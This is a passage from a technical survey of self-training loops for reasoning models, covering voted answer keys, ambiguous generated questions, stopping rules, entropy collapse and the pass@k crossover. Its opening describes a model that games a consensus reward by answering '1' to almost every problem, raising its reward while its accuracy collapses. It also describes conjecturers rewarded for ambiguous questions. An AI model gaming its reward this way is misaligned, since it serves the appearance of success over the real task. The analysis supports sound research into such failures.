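In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer whatever the question. That answer always wins the vote, so it always earns full reward. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model that ended up answering 1 to almost every problem. Its average training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of problems whose answer is 1. The paper's remedy is to use the reward to train only the reasoning before the final answer, not the text of the answer itself. This kept accuracy close to that of a model trained on true answers.

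### Why a reward for 50% agreement attracts bad questions

R-Zero's conjecturer is supposed to find questions at the edge of the prover's ability, but an unclear question can also split the prover's answers. For example, the question "In how many ways can you put four balls into a red box and a blue box?" has the answer 5 if the balls are identical and 16 if they are all different. If the prover reads the question each way half the time, its answers will split evenly and the conjecturer will earn the maximum reward. The conjecturer would earn nothing if it specified that the balls are identical and the prover then answered 5 every time.

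The filter also favors unclear questions. It keeps a question only if three to seven answers match. A question that splits the prover's answers evenly has an 89% chance of passing, compared with about 1% for a clear question that the prover gets right 95% of the time. As the prover improves, the filter removes more of the clear questions, but unclear ones can remain no matter how good the prover gets at counting.

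*Questioning the Questions* (2026) examined whether R-Zero's questions were valid, using GPT-5.6 Sol to judge 200 from each of five rounds. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth, and the agreement filter increased the proportion of invalid questions. Invalid questions have no right answer for a vote to find, so their growing share probably explains much of the fall in the accuracy of R-Zero's answer key.

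To test whether invalid questions are harmful, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions contained the same 766 valid questions. The first also contained 507 invalid questions, and the second contained those 507 after GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired them while trying to keep their subject and difficulty. The researchers conclude that invalid questions contribute to the prover's decline.

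R-Zero's filter is reasonable because it removes questions on which hardly any answers agree, and these are often ill-posed or have an unreliable voted answer. Turning it off lowered the average mathematics score from 49.07 to 47.35. But the filter lets through ambiguous questions whose answers split between two or three readings.

### AERO's second opinion

*AERO* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vote with a kind of second opinion. A single model writes questions, answers them and criticizes the answers. It answers each question 16 times and measures the spread of the answers on a scale from 0, when they are all the same, to 1, when they are all different. It keeps questions that score between 0.3 and 0.7. An even split between two answers scores only 0.25, so AERO would set aside the question about the balls as too easy. It would also set aside the question about the car as too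 easy, even though the prover usually gets it wrong.

AERO takes the two most common answers to each question it keeps. It shows the model a solution that led to the first answer, tells the model to assume the solution is wrong, and has it solve the question again. Then it does the same with the second answer. If the two new solutions end in the same answer, AERO treats that answer as correct. Otherwise it drops the question from the prover's training.

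Suppose 45 wins the vote and 40 comes second, but 40 is right. The model is then asked to find fault with each answer. It may notice the mistake in 45 and get 40 instead, and it may find nothing wrong with 40 and get 40 again. The question then enters the training set with 40 as its answer. But the model still has no outside information, so both new solutions can reach the same wrong answer.

Gao and colleagues compared this procedure with a plain vote over five rounds of training, using answers from the model DeepSeek-R1 as the reference:

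| Round | Voted answers right | AERO's answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.00% | 72.27% |
| 2 | 62.32% | 74.97% |
| 3 | 44.53% | 64.53% |
| 4 | 43.28% | 61.04% |
| 5 | 35.06% | 50.91% |

The correction helps, but nearly half of the answers were still wrong by the last round. Some of the advantage may come from dropping difficult questions rather than correcting mistakes. The correction improved the final model modestly. On nine benchmarks in mathematics, physics and general reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 45.7 before training, 46.9 after training with AERO using a vote, and 48.5 after training with the correction.

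A more cautious remedy, proposed in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), is to give an answer positive reward only if it has enough support and a clear lead over the runner-up. A strict version of this rule would reject the answer 45 at 60% support but accept it at 92%, so the rule has to be in place before the loop makes the model confident. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* instead gives tool-verified answers more weight in the vote, which brings back an outside check where one is available.

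### When voting helps

Voting still often works surprisingly well. When He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 problems, training on the voted answers at first worked at least as well as training on the true answers, as measured on three sets of contest problems.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026), two of whose authors also worked on R-Zero, offers an explanation. The question about the car shows what a wrong vote does to a question in isolation, but a training step adds up the adjustments from a whole batch of problems and applies the total to one network. In batches of 64 or more, a problem's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the other problems accounted for the rest.

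The effect of wrong votes therefore depends on whether their errors push the model in a common direction. In an idealized example, 200 adjustments of one unit each add up to 200 units if they all point the same way, while 50 that point in unrelated directions add up to only about √50, or 7. Wilson and colleagues found that, in five models, the adjustments from correct votes shared a direction, while the errors from wrong votes were about as unrelated as random noise. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still moved the model toward the right answer on 82% of them.

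They also changed some of the true grades to see which errors do damage. Reversing a random 20% of the grades left the expected direction of the update unchanged. They then reversed 20% by a rule, marking the longest correct solutions wrong and the shortest wrong solutions correct. The update's alignment with the correct update fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When they reversed 31% by this rule, the update pointed slightly the wrong way.

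Training on true answers produced a better model than training on votes. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, the base model's majority answer over 64 samples was right 74.7% of the time. This rose to 77.2% after 20 steps of training on votes, compared with 84.5% after training on true answers. The gap was much smaller on single attempts, where training on votes raised accuracy by 23.7 points and training on true answers raised it by 26.2. Training on votes seems mainly to make a model give its most common answer more reliably.

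These runs were short, and models have collapsed in longer ones. In a study by He and colleagues, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data, even with settings tuned for stability. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail when many problems invite the same misconception or when training repeats the same problems. R-Zero may be especially prone to the first problem, because a single conjecturer writes all the questions and looks for ones on which a single prover gives conflicting answers.

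The evidence on repeated problems is less clear. He et al. found that training sets of 32 or 128 problems caused no collapse within 600 steps, though the model saw each problem many times, while sets of 512 or more always did. When they trained the model on 32 problems where nearly every vote was wrong, it became fixed on its wrong answers to those problems, but its scores on other contest problems improved. They suggest that a model can memorize a few answers without otherwise changing much. Voting is therefore a fairly safe way to adapt a model to a small set of problems, but not a way to keep improving it indefinitely.

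The starting model also affects how long training stays stable. In the same study, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40. The base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B lasted until about step 200, and a version already fine-tuned on reasoning stayed stable throughout.

### Starting from easy problems with known answers

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, report that the answer key their model produced improved from round to round. Their method, EasyRL, begins with ordinary reinforcement learning on 2,000 fairly easy problems with known answers. The model then works on 18,000 harder problems without seeing the answers. If its attempts at a problem agree, EasyRL accepts the shared answer. If they differ only moderately, the model reviews them and settles on one. EasyRL leaves the remaining problems for a later round, when the model may be more certain. Every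 round also includes the 2,000 problems with known answers.

Over three rounds, the accuracy of the model's answers to the harder problems rose steadily. These are the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6 | 38.5 |
| Known answers to the 2,000 easy problems | 35.7 | 43.3 |
| EasyRL, three rounds | 40.3 | 50.6 |
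| Known answers to all 20,000 problems | 39.5 | 49.5 |

Matching a model that had ten times as many known answers is impressive, but the lead of about one point is too small to show that training on guessed answers works better than training on true ones.

The easy start isn't the only difference between EasyRL and R-Zero. EasyRL's problems come from an existing dataset, so they don't become harder or less clear as the model improves, and a better model gets more of them right. R-Zero needed answers to new, harder questions in every round. When Yu and colleagues trained EasyRL's larger model without the easy start, its average score, which here includes a science benchmark, was 3.5 points lower. Without the selection of reliable answers, it was 3.9 points lower, so choosing which guesses to trust mattered about as much. EasyRL's three rounds are too few to rule out a later decline, since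 R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model also improved for three rounds.

### When to stop

An unchecked loop can improve a model for a few rounds and then damage it, so the developer needs to know when to stop. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero with Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 42.99% in the fourth round and fell to 28.93% by the last. The usual warning signs, such as the randomness of the output and the variety of its wording, fluctuated without giving a clear signal.

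They propose measuring how much new material each round contains. After a round, they train a very small language model, with 160 million parameters, on the questions and answers from that round. They then measure how badly it predicts text, using the average of −log(probability) per token. The new information in round t is

Cₜ = (average for round t) − (average for round t − 1),

where the small model has trained only on round t − 1. If the new round is more of the same, the small model predicts both equally well and Cₜ is close to zero.

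The rule is to stop the loop once Cₜ has stayed below 10% of its first value for two rounds in a row. In the 15-round run, Cₜ reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Across six self-training methods, the first warning came one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping by this rule gave an average accuracy of 46.32%, compared with 39.01% when the loops kept running. The best checkpoints from each run averaged less than one percentage point higher than the rule's result, and a developer could find them only by testing on known answers.

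Training can also use the same measure to give more weight to unfamiliar questions and answers within a round. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average mathematics score was 50.18 with neither technique, 51.27 with reweighting alone, 52.49 with stopping alone and 53.55 with both. Stopping at the right time raised the score about twice as much as reweighting did. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the measurements add only about 2% to the computation in each round.

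But Cₜ measures only novelty, so a conjecturer that kept inventing new kinds of nonsense would keep Cₜ high, and the rule would let the loop continue. The rule is most useful to a developer who has no known answers. Anyone who can set aside a few hundred problems with reliable answers should also test the prover on them after every round, which would catch a decline even if the conjecturer's questions still looked new.

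## Loss of variety in the proofs a model can find

A self-improvement loop can make a prover worse even if it never accepts a wrong answer. The prover earns more total reward from the proofs it samples often than from its rare ones, so it learns to write the common ones even more often.

Suppose a theorem has two correct proofs. The prover writes a routine calculation in 40% of its attempts, a proof by induction in 10%, and something wrong in the other 50%. To keep the arithmetic simple, give the model one adjustable score for each of these three outputs, and let each output's probability be proportional to e raised to its score. One step of reinforcement learning then changes each score by

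step size × p × (r − J),

where p is the output's probability, r is its reward and J is the pass rate. Both proofs earn the same reward, but the score of the calculation rises four times as much because the prover writes it four times as often. With a step size of 5, the probabilities change like this:

| Training steps | Calculation | Induction | Wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 10% | 50% |
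| 1 | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| 2 | 88% | 7% | 5% |

The pass rate rises from 50% to 95%, but the induction proof ends up rarer than it was at the start, even though it earned full reward every time. This does no harm on this theorem, but it makes the prover more likely to fail on a theorem that only induction can prove, if the prover no longer tends to try induction.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a model's output is. A prover choosing between two tactics has an entropy of 1 bit if it picks each half the time, and 0.08 bits if it picks one of them 99% of the time. In the example above, entropy falls from 1.36 bits to 0.64. Some decline is healthy, since a model that learns to avoid mistakes becomes more predictable. In an entropy collapse, the model soon gives nearly the same output on every attempt, whether or not that output is correct.

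### The pass@k crossover

Single-attempt scores can hide this kind of narrowing. Suppose model A has a pass rate of 0.9 on half of a set of problems and 0 on the rest, while model B has a pass rate of 0.3 on all of them:

| Attempts per problem | Model A solves | Model B solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 30% |
| 2 | 49.5% | 51% |
| 4 | 50% | 76% |
| 16 | 50% | 99.7% |

A is better for someone who wants one answer to each question, while B is better for someone with a proof assistant, who can check thousands of attempts and needs only one to work. B is also a better starting point for a self-improvement loop, because it produces accepted proofs of every problem, whereas A has no proofs to train on for half of them.

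If training turns a model like B into one like A, it raises the model's single-attempt score by half but halves the number of problems the model can solve at all. On a graph of pass@k against k, the curves for the model before and after training cross, which researchers call the pass@k crossover.

### Whether training goes beyond the base model

The best-known evidence of a crossover comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning on correct final answers. Each model had up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On one set of science problems, a 32-billion-parameter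 base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

In a separate run, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
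| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the drop in pass@256 came late in training. After 150 steps, the model had lost only about one point, and a model trained with one of the five other algorithms tested had gained half a point. By step 450, the model had gone through its 2,000 training problems nearly 30 times. The last 150 steps did little to improve its success rate on single attempts at the test problems, and they lowered pass@256 by 2.7 points.

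Yue and colleagues also found that the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, while the trained version solved 19, all of which the base version also solved. They conclude that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but doesn't teach it new ones.

Some of these solutions may be lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. A more random model also makes more varied guesses. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues removed the problems that seemed easiest to guess, which left 18, and the curves still crossed. They also read the solutions to the hardest remaining problems that the base model had solved. For five of the six problems they could judge, at least one solution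 had sound reasoning. This suggests that the base model wasn't only guessing, though six problems is a small sample.

The main reply came from ProRL, an Nvidia project whose researchers argued that reinforcement learning does expand what a model can do if it runs for long enough on varied tasks. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps, with measures to keep its entropy up.

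Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tested this claim one question at a time. (Four of them had also worked on ProRL.) They gave the models before and after training the same number of attempts at each of 3,404 questions, usually thousands, and counted the questions that each could solve:

| | Mathematics | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both models solve it | 1,349 | 1,039 |
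| Only the trained model solves it | 9 | 39 |
| Only the base model solves it | 62 | 113 |
| Neither solves it | 127 | 666 |

Luck can't explain this imbalance. If both models have a 1 in 4,096 chance of solving a question per attempt, and each makes 4,096 attempts, the question will look like a gain 23% of the time and a loss 23% of the time. Chance would therefore produce about as many gains as losses, but there were 175 losses and 48 gains. Guessing could still explain some of the losses, especially in mathematics, where a model can get credit for a numerical answer alone.

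The results also vary widely between tasks. On a graph-coloring puzzle, training raised single-attempt success from 12% to 96%, but both the base and trained models solved every instance when given 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, the trained model solved 28% of instances in a single attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40% and the trained model 30%. On three other puzzles, an earlier version of the ProRL model stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts tested. So training sometimes enables a model to solve new problems, though in these tests the model more often lost the ability to solve problems it could solve before.

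Wu and colleagues also found that in some trained models, the choice of each word became less predictable while the final answers became more uniform. A developer who tracked only the entropy of individual words, which measures this unpredictability, would have thought that variety was increasing.

The crossover still appears in newer models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons about reinforcement learning, reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. This is weak evidence on its own, because the drop in pass@64 would amount to one problem on a 30-problem test, from 20 solved to 19.

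The disagreement is partly about what it means for a model to "already" be able to solve a problem. A language model gives every possible proof some probability above zero, so in a sense every proof is already in the base model. If training raises a proof's probability from one in a trillion to one in a hundred, nobody would have found that proof by sampling from the base model, so it is reasonable to call it new. The experiments show that training on a fixed set of problems rarely produces such large increases, at least in models of this size. They don't rule out such increases in a loop that keeps supplying new problems of suitable difficulty, where each round can make slightly harder proofs likely enough to find.

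There is some evidence that self-improvement loops can achieve more than extra search or sampling alone. AlphaProof and the prover that Bailey and colleagues trained with a conjecturer both outperformed earlier versions of the same models that were given extra search or sampling.

### Rare proofs in Lean

Guessing the final answer is not an issue in Lean, because the model has to prove the theorem. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) looked for the crossover in Lean. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 2024 prover, with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. The training set had about 9,600 theorems, nearly all of which an earlier project had proved. The prover went through them once, with 32 attempts at each.

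On 200 held-out theorems, the trained prover did clearly better than the original when given up to 16 attempts per theorem, but worse when given hundreds.

To find out why, the researchers ranked the correct proofs of each theorem by how likely the original model was to write them, then checked whether training had made each proof more likely. Training usually raised the probability of the proofs that were already the most likely, but almost never that of the rarest ones, a pattern the researchers call rank bias.

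A short calculation shows why the rare proofs matter. Suppose training multiplies the pass rate on every theorem by 1.2. Its effect depends on the original pass rate and on the number of attempts:

| Original pass rate | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@512 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% to 60% | None (already about 100%) |
| 1/512 | 0.20% to 0.23% | 63% to 70% |

To improve pass@512, training has to help with theorems that the prover solves about once in 512 attempts. Correct proofs of these theorems are rare in the prover's output, and rank bias works against rare proofs.

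The researchers' remedy is an "unlikeliness reward", which pays slightly less for predictable proofs. They rank the attempts at a theorem from 0 for the most likely to G − 1 for the least likely, where G is the number of attempts. A correct proof earns

1 − 0.25 × (G − rank) / G,

and a wrong one still earns 0. With 32 attempts, the reward for a correct proof ranges from 0.75 if it is the most likely attempt to 0.99 if it is the least likely. If all 32 attempts succeed, the theorem is left out of training as usual, since otherwise the prover would be learning only to be unusual.

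They also found that taking several training steps on each batch helps. GRPO limits how far one batch can raise the probability of any proof. The common proofs reach this limit first, so the later steps raise the probability of the rare ones.

These are the numbers of training theorems solved during the single pass:

| Training | Theorems solved out of 9,600 |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
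| Two steps per batch | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Both | 8,065 |

The prover met each theorem only once in training, so it had not practiced on a theorem before the researchers counted its 32 attempts. (All the modified versions also had a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model. When the researchers tested that penalty by itself, it stopped the decline at large numbers of attempts but brought little improvement.)

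The unlikeliness reward slightly lowers success with one or two attempts, but this matters little when Lean can check hundreds. Extra training steps have larger drawbacks. A batch takes about 120 seconds to generate and check, plus about 70 seconds for each step, so a second step makes each batch take about 37% longer. With four steps, training became unstable.

He and colleagues then used both changes to train on a larger set of 11,000 theorems. With 128 attempts at each held-out theorem, the new prover solved 88.8%, up from 83.1% for the original. On miniF2F, whose problems are less like the training set, it solved 50.6%, up from 49.2%. DeepSeek's own reinforcement-learning version of the same model also beat the original on both tests at 128 attempts. So the crossover isn't inevitable, even with fairly ordinary training.

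### When the conjecturer loses its reward

Entropy collapse does further damage when a conjecturer depends on the prover's results. If a prover with a pass rate of one half on a problem makes eight independent attempts, the chance that they all succeed or all fail is less than 1%. But if it writes the same proof eight times, the measured pass rate is 0 or 1 for every problem, however well the conjecturer has judged the difficulty.

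Bailey and colleagues saw this loss of variety in Self-Guided Self-Play. When they used CISPO, the group-comparison rule that had ranked last without a conjecturer, the prover's entropy collapsed and its pass rates clustered at 0 and 1. The conjecturer gets no reward for problems at either extreme, so it had nothing to learn from. Adding it left the estimated ceiling on the share of targets solved essentially the same as with CISPO alone.

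When the prover was trained with plain REINFORCE only on problems it solved at most half the time, entropy stayed stable and the conjecturer learned to write problems with a wide spread of pass rates. Without a conjecturer, entropy declined under the same rule, though more slowly than under CISPO. The practice problems therefore seem to help keep the prover varied, which in turn gives the conjecturer useful feedback.

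Bailey and colleagues suggest that CISPO could still work with a small reward for unpredictability or a penalty for moving away from the original model. They didn't test either combination.

### Model collapse

Variety can also disappear by chance. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues described "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. When each version of a model trains on text written by the previous one, rare content disappears first, and later versions become more uniform and less accurate. Wang and colleagues, who proposed stopping a loop once new rounds add little, cite this work as one explanation for why self-training deteriorates.

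A prover can lose techniques over repeated rounds of training on its own proofs, even if each version uses every technique at the same rate as its training data. If each version trains on 100 proofs by the last one, and the last one uses some technique 1% of the time, the chance that none of the 100 proofs uses it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, no later version will use it. Variety can be measured as the chance that two randomly chosen proofs use different techniques. In this example it falls by an average of 1% per round, so it halves about every 69 rounds, even though nothing favors one technique over another.

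The usual reply is that developers can keep the old data. If a developer starts with 100 human proofs, adds 100 new ones in each round and always trains on the whole collection, each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total and can shift it less. In the same model, the total expected loss of variety stays below 1%, however many rounds the loop runs. This is one reason for developers to mix in human proofs, as in AlphaProof's main loop, or to retrain on everything proved so far, as Dong and Ma did.

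A proof checker such as Lean keeps errors from building up from one version of the model to the next, which makes the loop much safer than one that trains on unchecked text. But the checker can't add variety, because it only accepts or rejects the attempts it receives. If the prover stops producing induction proofs, Lean has none to accept.

Filtering can even speed up the loss. Suppose a prover uses automatic tactics in half of its attempts, which succeed 80% of the time, and induction in the other half, which succeed 20% of the time. The accepted proofs are then 80% automatic. If the next version copies that mix and the success rates stay the same, 94% of its accepted proofs will be automatic. In the version after that, more than 98% will be. To bring induction back, the developer has to supply old proofs that use it, or problems that the prover can't solve without it.

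### Repetition among generated questions

A conjecturer can narrow too. Its questions may become contrived, as in the long chains of "or" clauses, but perfectly sensible questions can also repeat themselves. Consider these two:

- A farm has 20 chickens and rabbits with 56 legs in all. How many rabbits are there?
- A parking lot has 20 motorcycles and cars with 56 wheels in all. How many cars are there?

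Both problems have the answer 8 and require the same calculation, so a conjecturer that only changes the setting from farms to parking lots gives the prover nothing new to learn.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that R-Zero's conjecturer often repeats questions. R-Zero penalizes similar questions, but it compares only their wording, and only within the current batch, so the conjecturer can avoid the penalty by rewording a question or reusing one from an earlier round. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare new questions with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds. The share that it judged equivalent to an earlier question rose from 71% to 84% over the run, while R-Zero's own repetition penalty fell.

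The R-Diverse system changes how the loop measures repetition. A small coding model turns each question into a short Python program that solves it, with names such as "rabbits" replaced by neutral variables. Another model converts the program into a list of numbers, so that programs with similar steps get similar lists. The system stores the lists from every round and penalizes a new question for being too close to any one earlier question, or too close on average to all of them. Questions reused from earlier rounds make up 30% of the prover's training set.

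These are the average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Base, which began at 42.6:

| | After three rounds | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| R-Diverse | 50.7 | 52.6 |

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system. The final score was 49.6 without the memory of earlier rounds, 50.5 when they went back to comparing the wording of questions, and 51.2 without the repeated old questions. The memory of earlier rounds therefore seems to matter most.

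R-Diverse reduced repetition, but GPT-4o still classified 53% of its questions at the end as equivalent to earlier ones, down from 59%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the average score rose, but the score on the 2025 AIME fell from 16.7 before training to 12.2 after five rounds. The method adds two extra models to the loop and works only for questions that a short program can represent, so it suits word problems much better than theorems. It also keeps R-Zero's voted answers, so the prover can still learn a wrong answer from a new question.

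### More attempts, penalties and outside help

The simplest way to find rare proofs is to make more attempts at each problem during training. A proof that the model has a 1/100 chance of producing on each attempt will appear in 16 attempts only 15% of the time, but in 512 attempts more than 99% of the time. If the proof doesn't appear, training can't reward it, and may make it less likely by raising the probability of other outputs.

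Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, tried this on the ProRL model, which had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. They continued its training in two ways, with 16 or 512 attempts per problem:

| Training | Extra hours on 64 GPUs | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 steps of ProRL | 0 | 61.69 |
| Continued with 16 attempts | 56 | 62.08 |
| Continued with 16 attempts | 134 | 62.02 |
| Continued with 512 attempts | 98 | 62.62 |
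| Continued with 512 attempts | 174 | 63.03 |

With 512 attempts per problem in training, the model kept improving after the other version had stalled. Liu and colleagues argue that some supposed limits of reinforcement learning come from making too few such attempts. They may be right, but the improvement was 1.3 points and took about 11,000 GPU-hours. The paper's tests also focus on single-attempt success, so they don't show whether the model could solve more problems than before if given thousands of attempts. Yue and colleagues slightly improved pass@k by raising training attempts from 8 to 32, but the base model still overtook the trained one as k increased.

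Making more attempts per problem wastes less computing than one might expect. Fewer problems have only successes or only failures, so the usable share of samples rose from 41% to 62%. The GPUs also generated samples twice as fast, because they work more efficiently on many attempts at the same problem.

Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point takes less computation, but the evidence that it preserves variety is mixed. A strong penalty prevented the decline in He and colleagues' Lean experiment. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, a penalty with a coefficient 100 times smaller left single-attempt accuracy about the same and made pass@128 much worse. A developer can also make the trained model's output more random when it attempts problems. When Yue and colleagues raised the randomness until the entropy matched the base model's, the trained model improved slightly but still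 fell short of the base model, so reduced randomness explains only part of the loss.

Training on solutions from outside the loop adds new abilities more reliably than reinforcement learning does. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset by imitating worked solutions and by reinforcement learning. On the Minerva benchmark, reinforcement learning led 40.8% to 36.0% with one attempt per problem, but imitation led 66.9% to 55.2% with 256 attempts. Imitation kept or increased the number of solvable problems on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four.

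A loop may need very few worked solutions from a teacher. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find problems just within its reach and just beyond it. They took ten of each kind, had a teacher provide worked solutions, and trained the model on those 20 examples. They then applied ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated the whole procedure three times.

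Across five models, reinforcement learning alone lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 points from the base models' average, while reinforcement learning with the teacher's examples raised it by 9.8 points. The exact size of the gain is uncertain, because two of the three benchmarks have only 30 problems each and their answers are numbers that a model might guess. But the difference makes sense, because a worked solution can get learning started on a problem where every attempt fails. However, the loop then depends on a teacher that can solve problems the model can't, and there may not be one for the hardest problems.

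## What people still contribute

A teacher model's solutions are only one kind of outside help. Systems described as self-improving also depend on people, who write problems and proofs, design the rewards and read the output to see what has gone wrong. The full title of Zhao and colleagues' paper on Absolute Zero includes the phrase "Zero Data", but this means only that they gave the loop no collection of problems or answers. The system still used a good deal of human work, as did these two others:

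| System | Material for training | Choices made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | About 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, 1 million ordinary-language problems, 2,500 expert translations and 791 example variants | Custom tactics and about 100 elementary theorems added to Lean |
| Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS) | 3,323 theorems translated from existing problem collections | The guide's instructions and a ban on the tactic `try` |
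| Absolute Zero | One program that returns its input | Three types of puzzle, prompts that describe a good puzzle and a list of forbidden software packages |

All three also started with networks trained on large amounts of existing text or code. Minimo, which starts from axioms, is an exception, but people chose the axioms and it didn't get beyond elementary theorems.

Small human contributions can be important. AlphaProof used only 2,500 expert translations, but the translator that produced its 80 million formal statements was trained on them. Human proofs from Mathlib also remained in the training data throughout the main loop. For the 2024 olympiad, experts wrote the problems in Lean, and Hubert and colleagues used hand-written examples to show Gemini how to guess the answers.

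The instructions for SGS's guide are short, but Bailey and colleagues report that the wording greatly affects what the conjecturer writes. Anyone who wanted to use the method in another field would probably have to read generated problems and revise the instructions by hand, as the researchers did.

### Adding human examples to R-Zero

Most papers don't measure how much the human material helps. Yu, Liang and colleagues come closer in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) by adding different amounts of it to R-Zero's loop of generated questions and voted answers. Their system, R-Few, draws on WebInstruct, a set of about 232,000 questions and answers mined from the web. One version uses a random 1% of the set (about 2,300 items), and another uses 5% (about 11,600).

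R-Few uses these examples in two ways:

- The conjecturer sees between zero and five of them before it writes a question. With zero, it works much as in R-Zero. (The paper also describes a measure of similarity to the human examples that is supposed to keep the questions close to them, but the formula for the reward doesn't include it.)
- The prover trains on the human questions alongside the generated ones, with extra weight on the human ones. From both sources, it uses only questions that it gets right between 30% and 70% of the time.

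The prover's answers to generated questions still have to match a vote, so human examples don't remove the risk of learning a wrong answer. These are the average scores on nine benchmarks, five in mathematics and four in general reasoning:

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
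| General-Reasoner, with all of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With the larger model, R-Few matched General-Reasoner using only 5% of the data that General-Reasoner trained on. R-Few's lead of 0.7 points comes entirely from the AMC contest problems, where it scored 72.3 to General-Reasoner's 64.8. On the other eight benchmarks, General-Reasoner was ahead by an average of 0.1 points. With the smaller model, R-Few was 3.6 points behind. Yu and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of human guidance, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

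The comparison also lacks a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the 11,600 human items alone. Such a model might have gained much of the same benefit without any generated questions.

The researchers did remove other parts of the system, using the larger model and 5% of the data:

| Version | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Full R-Few | 71.0 | 38.9 |
| Conjecturer not trained | 68.0 | 37.4 |
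| No initial training of the conjecturer on the output format | 69.1 | 37.9 |
| No selection of questions by difficulty | 69.1 | 38.1 |

(The paper's text gives the losses from not training the conjecturer as 1.9 and 1.0 points. Those figures match the row for the initial format training, so the text probably refers to the wrong row.)

R-Zero averaged 67.6 on the same mathematics benchmarks. Using human examples with an untrained conjecturer therefore worked about as well as training the conjecturer without human examples, and doing both worked better than either. None of these versions removes the human examples from only the conjecturer or only the prover, so it isn't clear which use matters more.

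The examples seem to keep the questions from deteriorating. The researchers measured variety by counting different pairs of neighboring words. In R-Zero, this measure fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It then rose, but only because the questions had become extremely long, and longer texts naturally contain more different pairs. R-Few's questions became harder while keeping about the same length and variety. But the prover trained for only 100 steps, so the experiment can't show whether a few thousand examples would prevent drift in a much longer run.

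Human examples also give developers some control over what a system learns. When all the examples came from one subject, the model usually improved most in that subject. Mathematics examples were the most useful overall, and their benefits were especially clear in physics.

### Questions drawn from documents

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses human writing but doesn't need ready-made questions. Its conjecturer reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents, writes a question about it and takes the answer from the passage. The same model plays both conjecturer and prover, but the prover sees only the question, so it has to work out or recall information that the conjecturer gets from the passage.

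One passage gives the diameters of the Sun and Moon and the distance from Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the conjecturer simply asked for the Moon's diameter. Later, it asked about an alien planet whose moon is the same size as ours, orbits at 374,000 km and exactly covers a star the size of the Sun. How far away is the star? The two objects have to look the same size, so the distance is

374,000 × 1,391,000 / 3,475 ≈ 149,700,000 km.

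The closest of the four options was 149,600,000 km, the Earth–Sun distance in the passage. The later question tests geometry, unlike the first, which tests only memory.

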